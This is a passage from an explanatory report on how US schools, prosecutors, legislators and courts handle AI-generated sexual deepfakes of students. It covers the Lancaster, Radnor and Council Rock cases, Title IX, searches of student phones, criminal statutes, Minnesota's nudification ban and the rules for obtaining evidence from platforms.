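In December 2024, District Attorney Heather Adams announced charges against two boys, including 59 counts each of sexual abuse of children. Her office counted 60 victims, including 48 students at the school and one adult. Adams did not charge anyone at the school because, under the exclusion for child-on-child harm, staff did not have to report the offences the boys faced when another child was responsible. She urged legislators to change that.

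The families' lawyer disagreed, arguing that mandated reporters must report an allegation whether or not they believe it, and that fake sexual images of children were illegal long before 2024. He was right that federal law already banned such images, but a separate statute determines whether a teacher must report them, and Adams had the better reading of that statute. Her decision settled only whether anyone at the school had committed a crime. A school can comply with a reporting law and still have failed the girls. Nothing in the exclusion stopped staff from calling the police voluntarily in November 2023, just as nothing stopped them from using ChildLine in June.

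On 12 March 2026 both boys, by then 16, admitted 59 felony counts of sexual abuse of children, plus conspiracy and a misdemeanour, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *2 Teenagers Admit in Juvenile Court to Numerous Felonies* (2026). The office, whose tip line had taken the first report, was now prosecuting the case. Its *2 Teens in Lancaster Co. Juvenile Court Ordered to Serve Probation* reports that on 25 March Judge Leonard Brown gave each boy six months' juvenile probation and 60 hours of community service, barred them from contacting the victims, and ordered them to pay $12,000 each towards counselling costs. Brown said adults would probably have been headed for state prison, as Scolforo (2026) reported in *Two private school boys get probation for using AI*. The boys can have the case expunged after two years if they stay out of trouble.

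Parents began one lawsuit in 2024. In June 2026 more than a dozen parents and their daughters sued Lancaster Country Day School and several unnamed AI companies in federal court, according to Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*. The school asked the court in July to dismiss the case. On 23 November, 13 students and 18 of their parents filed a second amended complaint, which Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026) describes. The families accuse the school of negligence and of "deliberate indifference" to sexual harassment under Title IX. Private schools often fall outside that law, but the families argue that this one came under it by accepting federal internet subsidies and a pandemic loan.

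Prosecutors, the school and the families give different accounts of the same months. Only the first column below comes from an official investigation. The school's position is from WHP 580's *School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit* (2026).

| Question | District attorney, December 2024 | School, July 2026 | Families, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the school do about the tip? | It called neither police nor ChildLine at the time | It investigated and gave its findings to the Attorney General in December 2023 | It did little more than interview the boy, who denied it |
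| Did law enforcement know in 2023? | Police began investigating after parents came forward in 2024 | Yes, because the tip went through the Attorney General's Office | The only police report came from a parent, on 29 May 2024 |
| Did staff break a duty to report? | No crime, because the law excluded child-on-child harm | No | Yes, and nobody called ChildLine |

The school filed a ChildLine report on 4 June 2024, so the families' claim about ChildLine can be true only of the period before then. The families also allege that the school discouraged students from talking to police and withheld the yearbook from investigators, and that an administrator told parents "boys will be boys". No trial has tested these claims.

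The school's strongest point is that a state law enforcement agency had the tip and could have sent it to local police. If that is right, the Attorney General's Office shares responsibility for the six-month delay. But this does less to excuse the school, which knew the boy and the girls and could have spoken to other students, while the state had an anonymous message about strangers. When a tip line sends a message to one institution without telling the other, each can assume the other is dealing with it. A principal who receives such a tip should phone the local police and ask whether they have seen it.

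### The staff member who investigated her own case

404 Media obtained police reports in 2024 about a high school where students had used AI to "undress" about seven underage classmates in photos from Instagram. The outlet's later account does not name the school, but it was probably Issaquah High School in Washington state, because the events fit Singer's report on that school. Administrators had not told the police, who learned of the images from three separate parents and treated the matter as a possible sex crime against children.

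The school had put its internal investigation in the hands of a staff member who was herself a victim of the fake nudes. She could not be expected to stay neutral while questioning boys about fake pictures of her own body, and a defence lawyer could cite her involvement to attack every note she took. Staff are common targets, so a school's plan needs a second investigator, and the school needs to start by asking anyone about to take on the job whether they appear in the images.

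Parents brought in the police at both schools, although Washington's law had no exclusion like Pennsylvania's. If the Washington school was Issaquah, a clear statute would not have been enough, because staff also have to recognise that it covers fake nudes. Delays have also happened elsewhere in Pennsylvania, including one of five days in the Council Rock district, near Philadelphia. Several districts put off reporting because they didn't know how to handle such images, according to KYW Newsradio's *Pa. lawmakers want to expand mandatory reporting requirements to cover AI deepfakes*.

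### Pennsylvania changes its law

Pennsylvania's legislators took almost two years to act on Adams's request. The state Senate passed one version, Senate Bill 1050, in November 2025. News From The States' *Pa. bill closing 'gap' for AI-generated child sexual abuse materials* describes the committee amendment that added images shared by minors. In April 2026, Representative Nikki Rivera of Lancaster introduced House Bill 2474. In support of it, House Democrats cited Lancaster and a 2025 case in Bucks County, where two middle school students made sexual deepfakes of 12 girls. The two bills differed mainly in how soon the duty would begin, according to an argument published by News From The States.

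Governor Josh Shapiro signed House Bill 2474 in late October 2026, after the legislature passed it unanimously (O'Mara, *Pennsylvania passes anti-hazing law after Cheltenham High School football abuse case*, 2026). The law includes parts of the Senate bill and also makes hazing reportable. According to WHP 580's *New Law Tightens Reporting Rules After AI Child Porn Cases* (2026), it takes effect 90 days after signing, which means late January 2027. Rivera's original text had allowed a year.

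The bill as introduced closed the gap in two ways. It added unlawful dissemination of an intimate image and sexual abuse of children (the offence the Lancaster boys admitted) to the crimes that staff must report even when a child commits them. It also required mandated reporters to report whenever they have reasonable cause to suspect that sexual imagery of a minor exists, real or artificial, whether or not a minor made it. This separate duty does not depend on the definition of child abuse. The Altoona Mirror's *Pennsylvania law expands protections against AI abuse, hazing* (2026) describes the signed law in similar terms and adds that the state Department of Human Services must forward the reports to law enforcement.

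The bill requires a report to ChildLine, and the department then passes that report on, though supporters often described the bill as a requirement to notify the police. A school that wants an officer to call back before the school day ends should still phone the local police itself.

After an incident at Radnor High School in December 2025, parents also asked Shapiro for statewide standards on how schools should respond to deepfakes, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The reporting duty doesn't provide these, so a principal can call ChildLine within ten minutes and then summon the girls over the intercom. *Mothers, victims raise awareness about AI deepfakes at community forum in KOP* (Smith, 2026) quotes Audrey Greenberg, whose daughter was a target at Radnor, calling at the May forum for rules that make schools "respond in a way that protects victims".

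### Whether a required report does more good than harm

Rivera argues that the law removes guesswork, since staff no longer have to work out whether a child meant harm or whether an image is real. The law does remove those two questions, but staff must still decide whether they have reasonable cause to suspect anything. In the Lancaster case, they had to decide after an anonymous rumour and then a denial. Even under the law, a nervous administrator could have persuaded himself that the denial settled the matter. Training should therefore make clear that a named student and a named app are enough, even after a denial.

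A report in November 2023 would probably have helped. Authorities say the boys were still collecting photos in 2024, so a visit from a detective that winter could have spared some of the girls. The district attorney did not break the 347 files down by date, so it is unclear how many. The benefit would also have depended on how quickly the police acted, and they took more than two months to seize a phone after parents came to them.

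Critics of mandatory reporting worry that it sends children to the police for things a school could handle. In CDT's 2024 survey, only 17% of parents approved of referring a student to law enforcement for a first offence of sharing sexual deepfakes, and 27% for a second. Students were harsher, and 42% did not think jail was too severe. Schools already tend to respond severely, since 71% of teachers said students caught sharing such images had been referred to police, expelled or suspended for more than three days. That figure combines all three responses, so it doesn't show how often schools call the police.

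When a school calls the police, prosecutors and juvenile courts decide whether the child is charged and what happens next. The Lancaster boys faced 59 felony counts each and received probation. But the school can't stop the process once it has called. Police in Florida arrested two middle school students in 2023 over fake nudes of classmates aged 12 and 13. A small department with no specialist may find an arrest simpler than a careful inquiry.

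The number of added reports is a weaker objection, at least for fakes. If several hundred American schools have a case each year, Pennsylvania, with about 4% of the country's people, would have perhaps twenty or thirty. Even ten times as many would add little to the tens of thousands of reports ChildLine receives each year.

The broad wording of the bill is more troubling. A duty to report any sexual imagery of a minor, real or fake, appears to cover a 16-year-old who sent a picture of herself to her boyfriend and now regrets it. If she confides in a counsellor, the counsellor must tell ChildLine, and the state must tell the police. Some girls in that position will say nothing. Few teenagers are comfortable taking such things to school staff as it is, and even fewer probably will be if schools become known for calling the police.

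A narrower reporting duty would keep most of the benefit. Legislators could require a report whenever someone made or shared the image without the consent of the person in it. That would cover every fake nude of a classmate and every leaked photo, but leave a counsellor some judgement when the only person involved is the girl who took the picture. Until a state narrows its law, counsellors should tell students, before the students start talking, what a counsellor has to report.

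## What the law lets schools and police do

A principal can suspend a student over a fake nude if the student broke a school rule, even if he committed no crime, and needs much less proof than a prosecutor would. A police officer can act only if the student's conduct matches an offence. The First Amendment, which protects speech, and the Fourth, which forbids unreasonable searches, bind police and public schools. They don't bind private schools such as Lancaster Country Day, where the enrolment contract and the student handbook set most of the limits on what the school can do.

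### Discipline for what students do at home

The main limit on school discipline for speech comes from *Tinker v. Des Moines* (1969), in which the Supreme Court sided with students suspended for wearing black armbands to protest the Vietnam War. The Court held that a public school may punish speech that materially and substantially disrupts the school, that officials can reasonably expect to do so, or that invades the rights of other students.

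Students often make fake nudes at home on their own phones, so a school's power to punish them depends heavily on how far *Tinker* applies off campus. The Court considered this question in *Mahanoy Area School District v. B.L.* (2021). A Pennsylvania teenager who had failed to make the varsity cheerleading squad posted a vulgar Snapchat message about school and cheerleading from a convenience store one weekend, and coaches suspended her from the junior varsity squad for a year. The Court ruled for her 8–1, reasoning that supervising children off campus is normally their parents' job, and that a school with power over speech at all hours could stop a student from saying some things at all.

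The justices nevertheless did not rule out off-campus discipline. Their examples of what a school might still regulate included severe bullying or harassment of particular people and threats aimed at teachers or students. A fake nude of a classmate is harassment of a particular person, so an administrator who does nothing because of *Mahanoy* has misread it. The boy would also struggle to show that the picture is protected speech. CSAM has no First Amendment protection, and most federal appeals courts that have considered photos altered to sexualise real children have ruled against the people who made or kept them.

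State law can give schools less authority than the Constitution allows. Pennsylvania's school code lets boards make rules for pupils while they are under school supervision, which includes the journey to and from school. The state's bullying statute focuses on acts in a school setting, but it lets a district extend its definition to outside acts that are severe, persistent or pervasive and that interfere with a student's education or disrupt the school. If a district's policy doesn't cover outside acts, a lawyer for a student suspended over one can easily argue that the district had no authority to punish it.

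### Radnor Township's policy

In spring 2026 the Radnor Township district, near Philadelphia, tried to define when it would act on off-campus deepfakes. In December 2025, freshman girls had learned that a male classmate had made sexual videos of them with AI. Police charged him with harassment, although they never found the videos. Parents accused the district of wrongly calling the incident "off-campus" and of failing to open a Title IX investigation.

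The school board changed its policies in April, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Radnor school district has banned 'nonconsensual use of generative AI'*. Students may not use generative AI to create, modify, share or solicit sexualised or intimate content about another person without consent, and the policy classes any such use as sexual harassment. The rule covers making an image, so the district doesn't have to prove that a student sent it to anyone. It also protects teachers, because it applies to content about any "person".

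The board did not specify when the rule would apply to a student at home. It added a line to the bullying policy promising examples in a later regulation. The revised harassment policy committed the district to investigating conduct "in the district's education program or activity", the language of Title IX.

Radnor school district administrators presented the regulation in May. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Radnor school district is looking to enlist outside experts*, it gives the district authority over off-campus behaviour that "materially and substantially disrupts the operations of the school". This is the *Tinker* test. Jannie Lau, who chairs the board's policy committee, thought almost any online harassment would meet it, because it would be "extremely rare" for such conduct not to affect the school.

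Audrey Greenberg, whose daughter was a victim, called the description of off-campus behaviour too vague. She argued that deepfakes damage girls' attendance, friendships and mental health, and that "the harm shows up in school every day". She wanted staff to tell the district's Title IX coordinator and central administrators as soon as a student reported AI-generated sexual content. Morgan Dorfman, another victim's parent, had told the board in April that the district's handling of the case sent the message that "unless something is seen in school, it doesn't count".

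Lau's interpretation is probably right in law, but a principal deciding what to do will read the regulation, not the chair's remarks. Disruption is also a poor measure of harm to one girl, since she can stop coming to class without disrupting anything. Radnor could fix this by listing a fake sexual image of a student or employee as an example of off-campus conduct that it will always investigate. This carries little legal risk, because a school that investigates a report has not yet punished anyone's speech.

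The parents also complained that better rules would not prevent a poor response, and the district addressed part of this complaint. Male administrators had interviewed some of the girls alone, and the regulation now requires staff to consider who should be present, given the student's age and sex. Lau also suggested hiring an outside law firm for Title IX investigations, because the district's own solicitor might have an interest in siding with the district.

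### Searching a student's phone

A school that can punish a student for a fake nude may still not be allowed to search his phone for the picture. In *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985), an assistant vice principal searched the purse of a 14-year-old suspected of smoking and found evidence that she was selling marijuana. The Supreme Court upheld the search, ruling that school officials need neither a warrant nor the "probable cause" required of police, only reasonable grounds to suspect that a search will turn up evidence of a broken law or school rule. The search must also stay within the scope of that suspicion and not be too intrusive given the student's age and sex and the seriousness of the offence.

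Police work under a stricter rule. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Court held that officers generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested, because a phone can hold years of private information. The Court has never decided how far that reasoning applies to a principal searching a student's phone. In *G.C. v. Owensboro Public Schools* (2013), a federal appeals court ruled against a Kentucky school where an official had read a student's text messages after a teacher caught him texting in class. The judges held that breaking a school's phone rules does not by itself justify a search of the phone's contents.

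If a student says she saw a fake nude on a named boy's phone, a principal would probably have reasonable grounds to look at his photos, but not at his messages to his parents. In California, the principal would usually still need consent or a warrant, because a 2015 state law on electronic communications covers public bodies in general.

A school rarely gains much from searching a phone, even when the search is lawful. Whoever opens the photo folder may see CSAM and may change records that an examiner needs later. The school can more easily defend taking the phone under its ordinary rules and holding it, unopened, while it calls the police, provided that it doesn't keep the phone for days.

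In *T.L.O.*, the Court did not decide which standard applies when school staff search with police or at their request. Some lower courts have since let school police officers use the school's easier standard when they are helping with a school matter. An officer who asks an assistant principal to look through a phone because he has no warrant runs a serious risk that a judge will exclude whatever they find.

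### Title IX in 2026

Title IX requires a school that receives federal money to respond when it knows of sexual harassment in its programme.

Schools that rely on 2024 guides still in circulation may be following a Title IX rule that no longer applies. The Biden administration's 2024 rule included AI-altered intimate images in its definition of harassment, according to Student Privacy Compass' *New Title IX Rule Defines Deepfakes as Sexual Harassment*. Federal courts in Kentucky and Texas struck that rule down in 2025, according to the National Women's Law Center's *Tennessee v. McMahon; Carroll Independent School District v. Department of Education*. Craig Trainor, then the acting federal official for civil rights in education, told schools in *Title IX Dear Colleague Letter Enforcement of 2020 Regulations* that the 2020 rule was binding and the 2024 rule was not. In December 2025, the Defense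 of Freedom Institute, an advocacy group, was still asking the Education Department to formally rescind the 2024 amendments in *Restoring Fairness, Due Process, Free Speech, and Equal Opportunity*.

The 2020 Title IX rule defines sexual harassment to include unwelcome conduct that a reasonable person would find so severe, pervasive and objectively offensive that it effectively denies someone equal access to education. The rule doesn't mention deepfakes, but a fake nude circulating among a girl's classmates can meet that test. A primary or secondary school has notice as soon as any employee, including a bus driver, knows about the harassment.

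The rule's main gap is that it doesn't cover some off-campus and online harassment. The National Women's Law Center's *How Schools Can Take Steps to Effectively Address Sexual Harassment* (2025) lists the incidents it covers, including any on campus, those at school-sponsored events elsewhere, and online incidents on a school network or platform. Schools must dismiss Title IX complaints about other incidents, though they may still use their own code of conduct. The Colorado Department of Education tells schools that harassment online or through AI can be covered when the school had substantial control over both the accused student and the setting. The U.S. Department of Education issued guidance on online harassment in January 2025 and lists it among its resources.

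A school can argue that Title IX doesn't apply when a boy makes a fake nude at home and sends it from his own phone outside school hours. That argument mostly fails if he or his friends then pass the image around at school, so the school needs to ask where students saw it before calling the incident off-campus.

When the rule applies, the school must offer the girl supportive measures, such as a change of timetable or extra time for coursework, whether or not she files a formal complaint. If she or her parents file one, the school investigates and gives both sides at least ten days to respond to the evidence. Someone other than the investigator then decides the case, and either side can appeal. The school may briefly pause the investigation for the police, but must keep supporting her. It generally can't punish the boy for sexual harassment under Title IX until the process ends, though it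 can remove him at once if he poses an immediate threat to someone's physical health or safety.

Families can't expect much help from the federal government. The Pregnant Scholar's *Department of Education resolutions fall to a new low* (2026) found that the department's civil rights office resolved no sexual harassment cases in the first year of President Trump's second term, and reached only seven resolutions in Title IX cases of any kind in the first half of 2026. The Pregnant Scholar is an advocacy project, but its counting method is unlikely to explain numbers this low. Families can still sue. Under *Davis v. Monroe County Board of Education* (1999), they can win damages if a school knew of severe harassment by a student and was deliberately indifferent to it, which the Lancaster families are trying to prove.

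### Crimes that may fit a fake sexual image

In most school cases, the charges come from state law because federal prosecutors seldom charge anyone under 18. Federal law applies in every state, but it matters more when the suspect is an adult, such as a school employee.

The federal CSAM law that makes it risky for staff to keep a copy of a fake also applies to the student who made it, if the image appears to show an identifiable minor in sexually explicit conduct. Knowingly possessing such an image is a crime. Distributing one, or making one to distribute, is punishable by up to 15 years in prison.

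But a fake nude doesn't always meet the definition. The term "sexually explicit conduct" covers only sexual acts and the "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals, anus or pubic area. A fake that shows a 15-year-old topless falls outside it, and a defence lawyer could argue that the same is true of one that shows her simply standing naked. The detective therefore needs to know what the picture shows, and a witness's description may be enough to start with.

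Sexual images of wholly invented children fall under obscenity law. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on sexual images that merely appear to show minors, because making them need not involve any real child. It left in place the ban on images altered to show identifiable minors. Congress responded in 2003 with a law against obscene images of minors, real or not. Prosecutors must normally prove that the image appeals to a prurient interest, is patently offensive by community standards and has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Possession at home is harder to prosecute, because in 1969 the Court protected the private possession of obscene material. A federal judge in Wisconsin relied on that decision in 2025 to dismiss a possession charge over AI-generated images, and the government appealed. A school is unlikely to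 encounter such a case unless police find the images on an employee's computer.

The Take It Down Act, the 2025 federal law on NCII, covers some of the nudity that CSAM law misses. Its ban on "knowingly publishing" real or fake intimate images took effect on 19 May 2025, a year before platforms had to remove such images (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan 2026, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*). An image counts if it shows uncovered genitals or the nipple of a girl past puberty. A fake must also be one that a reasonable person couldn't tell from a real photo.

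Under the federal Take It Down Act, when the image shows a minor, the prosecutor must prove that the person who published it meant to humiliate, harass or degrade the victim, or to arouse somebody. The maximum sentence is three years. When the image shows an adult, the maximum is two years, and the prosecutor must prove, among other things, that the victim did not consent and that publication caused harm or was meant to. Threatening to publish a fake in order to frighten or extort someone is also a crime. The Act excludes good-faith reports to police and requests for help, so a girl who shows a counsellor the picture she received doesn't break this law by doing so. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) reports that federal prosecutors in the Eastern District of New York announced two arrests under the Act.

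Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan say "almost every state" has criminal deepfake rules, but the exact number depends on which laws are counted. The campaign group Enough Abuse counted 45 states that had criminalised AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM by August 2025. Laws protecting adults from fake intimate images are separate, and a state can have one kind without the other. Some laws require proof that the offender meant to harass or harm the victim, and most of those covering adults punish sharing an image but not making it. If police can't prove what an image showed, they may use a general offence instead, as they did in Radnor with harassment.

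### Three cases

Suppose a 15-year-old boy uses a nudify app at home on a photo of a girl in his class. In one version, he keeps the image on his phone and tells nobody. In another, he posts it to a group chat of a dozen classmates. In a third, he makes and posts an image of his adult maths teacher instead.

| | Classmate, never shared | Classmate, group chat | Teacher, group chat |
|---|---|---|---|
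| School discipline | Doubtful unless word gets out | Yes | Yes |
| Title IX | Unlikely | Yes, if students share or view it at school; otherwise disputed | As for the classmate, since the law also protects staff |
| Federal CSAM law | Possession, if the image is explicit enough | Possession and distribution, if explicit enough | No |
| Take It Down Act | No, unless he threatens to publish it | Possibly, for nudity that CSAM law misses | Possibly, if it harmed her or he meant it to |
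| State law | Often, under CSAM law | Yes in nearly every state | Yes in most states |

When only the boy has seen the image, the law that fits best is the one against possessing CSAM, which is also the most serious. He may be guilty under it even though the girl doesn't know the image exists and the school has little ground to suspend him. Adults usually hear of an image because he showed it to somebody. Showing it on his phone on the bus would give the school a clear basis for discipline, but the Take It Down Act wouldn't apply because he hadn't published the image online.

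In the group chat, the other students may be breaking the law too if they knowingly keep the picture. It is less clear whether the boy who posted it "published" it under the Take It Down Act, which does not define the word. A defence lawyer could argue that posting to a private chat among friends is not publication. Prosecutors in most states can avoid the argument by charging him under state law.

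The teacher has less protection than her student because CSAM laws don't cover images of adults. If the boy keeps the image to himself, he commits no federal crime and probably no state crime. He would then be breaking only a school rule, if the school has one like Radnor's that prohibits making such an image of anyone. If he posts the image, the teacher may be able to use the Take It Down Act, state law and the school's harassment process, but an administrator who thinks these incidents happen only between students may not tell her about those options.

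### Clearer powers in England

In England, the Education and Inspections Act 2006 lets the head of a state-maintained school regulate pupils' behaviour off the premises, as far as is reasonable, without first proving disruption. Other legislation lets authorised staff search a pupil for an item they reasonably suspect has been used to commit an offence. If they find a phone and have a good reason, they can examine its files without a warrant. Government guidance tells staff never to view an indecent image of a child on purpose, and to hand the device to the police if they suspect it holds one.

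The criminal law also applies before an image is shared. Making an indecent "pseudo-photograph" of a child has been an offence since the 1990s, and making a fake intimate image of an adult without consent has been one since early 2026. Police in England could therefore investigate the boy who kept the fake image of his teacher to himself.

American legislators could copy the rule on making images of adults more easily than the English search powers. A state that gave schools similar powers to examine phones would still have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, and some US courts have found searches of students' phones unreasonable. Teachers with such wide powers will also sometimes search the phones of students who weren't involved.

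### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

All the criminal laws so far punish people who make or share images. In 2026 Minnesota tried to stop companies from supplying the tools. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person. Nudifying means altering or generating a picture to show an intimate part not shown in the original, so realistically that a reasonable person would believe it belongs to the identifiable person. The law exempts software that requires substantial skill to use.

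Minnesota was the first state to ban nudification technology outright, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*. Texas and California had already passed laws aimed at operators of nudification services. Minnesota's attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful use, and victims can sue for up to three times their losses. Local police have no role in enforcing the law.

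Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. *Elon Musk's AI company sues Minnesota Attorney General Ellison over nudification ban* (Griffith, 2026) describes the complaint. In it, xAI accepts that a state may ban spreading fake nudes of real people without their consent, but argues that this law goes much further. The law's definition of "intimate part" includes the breast, and xAI says it would therefore cover an AI image President Trump posted of himself and members of his cabinet bare-chested in the Lincoln Memorial reflecting pool.

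In MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), First Amendment scholar Jeff Kosseff raised other objections. The definition also covers the inner thigh, and the ban applies even if the person in the picture agreed to it. A company is liable even if it didn't know about the image or had tried to prevent it. Kosseff thought xAI had strong arguments, though he expected Minnesota to have an easier case than California had in defending a law against election deepfakes, which restricted political speech.

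In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues that the law regulates what a tool can do, not what anyone says with it. It also argues that xAI has no speech of its own at stake because users create the images, and that the company can't speak for users who want to nudify people, since it bans and even sues them.

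On breadth, they argue that the harm lies in exposing a body that someone chose to cover, so a photo of a swimmer in trunks is different from an image of a clothed man whom software has put into trunks. They add that a consenting adult can simply take a nude photo. On strict liability, they answer that xAI has failed to stop illegal uses of its tool even though it clearly knows how to identify and count them, since it reports 50,000 suspended accounts and 70,000 reports to NCMEC in 2026. They also use these figures against xAI's claim that existing laws are enough.

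The state has a strong argument about children, since CSAM is unprotected speech and a tool that refuses to make the picture helps a victim more than a later prosecution does. Its argument about satire is weaker. Its lawyers write that the realism requirement fully exempts parody, but also that a satirical image of a shirtless politician is acceptable "so long as it is generated without the use of automatic tools". If parody were fully exempt, the choice of tool wouldn't matter. The figures for xAI also provide little evidence about a careful company whose filters block almost every attempt and miss one.

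No court has yet decided whether Minnesota's AI nudification ban is constitutional. Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI a temporary order against the law on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September. He wrote that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State" and that xAI's delay in suing suggested it did not fear irreparable harm (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*). Frank also refused to suspend the law during the appeal (Miller, 2026, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*).

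On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, put the law on hold while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Judges who grant such an order usually think the company has a reasonable chance of winning, but it is unclear which argument persuaded them. An injunction normally binds only the parties to a case, and the attorney general is the only defendant, so a victim might still be able to sue a company under the law. Her lawyer would have to expect the company to raise every argument xAI has made.

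Legislators elsewhere don't have to wait for the result. They could ban tools that make sexual images of identifiable minors, using a narrower definition than Minnesota's and requiring proof that the company knew of the problem or ignored it. Such a law would apply even if the minor consented, and it would affect little satire. It would not cover teachers, but it would cover the students in nearly every school case described so far.

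## Getting evidence from phones, apps and platforms

To charge a student over a fake nude, police usually need the image, or at least a witness who saw it, and evidence linking it to the person who made it. Copies may be on several phones and several companies' servers, and some disappear within a day. Two school districts in the Philadelphia suburbs had cases less than nine months apart in 2025. Police obtained images from Snapchat in the Council Rock case, according to parents, but found none in the Radnor case.

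### Council Rock, March 2025

The fullest account of the Council Rock case comes from victims' parents interviewed for The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Radnor and Council Rock students made AI deepfakes of classmates*. By their account, boys at Newtown Middle School told the principal on Friday 14 March 2025 that a classmate had made naked images of girls. The principal met the accused boy and his father but did not call the police. The following Monday, a girl told her mother, who phoned the school and was told that the principal had "a list of parents" and had not got to it yet. The parents say police later told them that the school had contacted the department five days after the boys' report.

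The district gives a different account. Its spokesperson would not discuss the timing but said a police investigation "began promptly upon the district's notification". The school board's president, Edward Tate, said staff had alerted police within minutes of receiving credible information (Duffey, 2025, *Council Rock School Board Addresses AI-Image Case*). Both accounts could be true if administrators did not consider the boys' report credible until the fifth day. That would be a poor reason to wait, because the meeting with the principal had already given the accused boy a motive to delete evidence. The parents suspect there were more pictures than police saw.

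Newtown Township police investigated with the Bucks County District Attorney's Office. Parents say that police obtained images after subpoenaing Snapchat, and that the Snapchat data showed a second boy was involved. They also say there were 11 victims. An earlier newspaper report, *Council Rock middle schooler investigated over alleged deepfake images of girls* (2025), cited unnamed people and gave a figure of up to 12 girls.

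Officials have confirmed only the basic facts. The first charge became public in July 2025, according to *Student Charged After Allegedly Using AI For Making Inappropriate Images* (2025). A spokesman for the district attorney later said police had charged two juveniles under a state law against minors unlawfully sharing sexually explicit material. The parents say a juvenile court found both boys delinquent, the equivalent of a conviction.

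### Radnor, December 2025

On the evening of 2 December, five freshman girls at Radnor High School heard from boys that a classmate had made sexual videos of them. Their parents emailed the school the next morning, and the district says it contacted the police and child welfare authorities that day.

Police soon had leads. *New details about reported AI-generated video of Radnor High School students* (O'Halloran, 2025) reports that parents had told the department the boy used Movely, an app that animates still photos. 404 Media's *How Deepfakes Tore a High School Apart* quotes Snapchat messages from early December in which the boy told friends that his parents had taken his phone and that he had admitted to his parents only how much money he had spent. He had paid about $250 for a subscription through Apple's App Store. He also said he was writing on a school-issued device. Possible evidence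 therefore included the phone, the school device, the payment record and the accounts of friends who knew about the app. It is unclear when police first saw the messages.

A week after the first reports, Police Chief Chris Flanagan told O'Halloran that his department had no copy of the video, and he asked anyone with information or images to contact detectives. A teenager who still had a copy had good reason to hesitate, because handing it over meant admitting to possessing what might be CSAM. Detectives may do better to approach the likely recipients one at a time, with their parents present, after a prosecutor has decided how to treat students who cooperate.

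Only the parents have described what police did next. They say police told them that the boy admitted making videos of the girls dancing in thong bikinis, that the app was gone from his phone, and that the videos were not on the phone. They say police also told them the department had not subpoenaed the app or any social media company. The parents did not believe the boy's version, and one mother said her daughter had heard that the video showed her naked. Flanagan and the county district attorney's office declined to comment to the Inquirer.

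On 16 January, the district said in a message that the police investigation had ended and that no evidence "depicted anything inappropriate". A week later, police announced a harassment charge, according to CBS News' *A juvenile was charged in an AI-generated image case in Radnor Township*. Police said they had investigated whether someone had used AI to make sexualised images of numerous juveniles without their consent. The district maintains that neither its own investigation nor the police's found evidence that the images remained or that anyone had shared them. If nobody asked Snapchat or the app's maker, as the parents say, that finding covers little more than the boy's phone and what students told adults.

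### Where the copies are and how long they last

| Place | What it may hold | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's phone | The fake, the original photo, the app, his messages | Until he deletes it, and often about 30 days more in a "recently deleted" folder |
| Recipients' phones | Saved pictures, screenshots, messages | Until each person deletes them |
| Snapchat's servers | Saved or unopened pictures, records of who sent what | About a day for most opened messages; until deletion for saved ones |
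| The nudify app's servers | The uploaded photo, the fake, the account, login records | Whatever the company decides |
| App store and card company | Date and amount of the purchase, the account that paid | Usually years |

Snap, the company that runs Snapchat, designed the service to delete what users send. According to Snap's *Law Enforcement Guide* (2020), its servers delete a picture once every recipient has opened it, and an unopened one after 30 days. The rules change from year to year. In the 2020 guide, group chat messages lasted 24 hours whether or not anyone had opened them, while a Snapchat support page online in December 2021 allowed up to a week. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes a newer policy under which messages disappear within 24 hours after all recipients have opened them. A detective should check the current rules but assume that most of what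 students send will be gone within two days.

The Council Rock images probably survived because somebody saved them. Snapchat users can save a picture in a chat or in Memories, the app's online storage, where it stays until they delete it. Snap can give police the contents of Memories, except for an encrypted folder called My Eyes Only, which it cannot open.

Other services keep much more. Discord generally stores messages until a user deletes them. This helps explain how investigators in Lancaster found 347 images and videos in its records even though police started work six months after the first tip. If the Lancaster boys had traded their pictures on Snapchat, the same delay might have left police with almost no evidence.

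Deleted files used to be easier to recover from phones than they are now. Snap (2013) said its app deleted opened pictures with the phone's ordinary delete command, without otherwise wiping them, so an examiner could sometimes recover them. Modern phones encrypt each file with its own key and discard the key on deletion, which usually makes the contents unrecoverable. An examiner may still find thumbnails, a cloud backup, a list of installed apps or a second copy on a tablet. Flanagan did not explain how his officers examined the Radnor boy's phone, so it is unclear whether anyone looked for such traces or only checked the photo album.

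### Consent, preservation requests, subpoenas, court orders and warrants

The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, governs what US companies may tell police about their users. The more private the information, the more police must show to obtain it.

| Tool | Who approves it | What police get |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The phone's owner, often with a parent | What is on the phone, within agreed limits |
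| Preservation request | Nobody outside the police department | Nothing yet, but the company saves a copy |
| Subpoena | Usually a prosecutor, grand jury or court | Name, email address, phone number, login times, payment details |
| Court order under section 2703(d) | A judge, on specific facts showing that the records are relevant | The above, plus logs of who messaged whom and when |
| Search warrant | A judge, on probable cause | The above, plus messages, photos and location |

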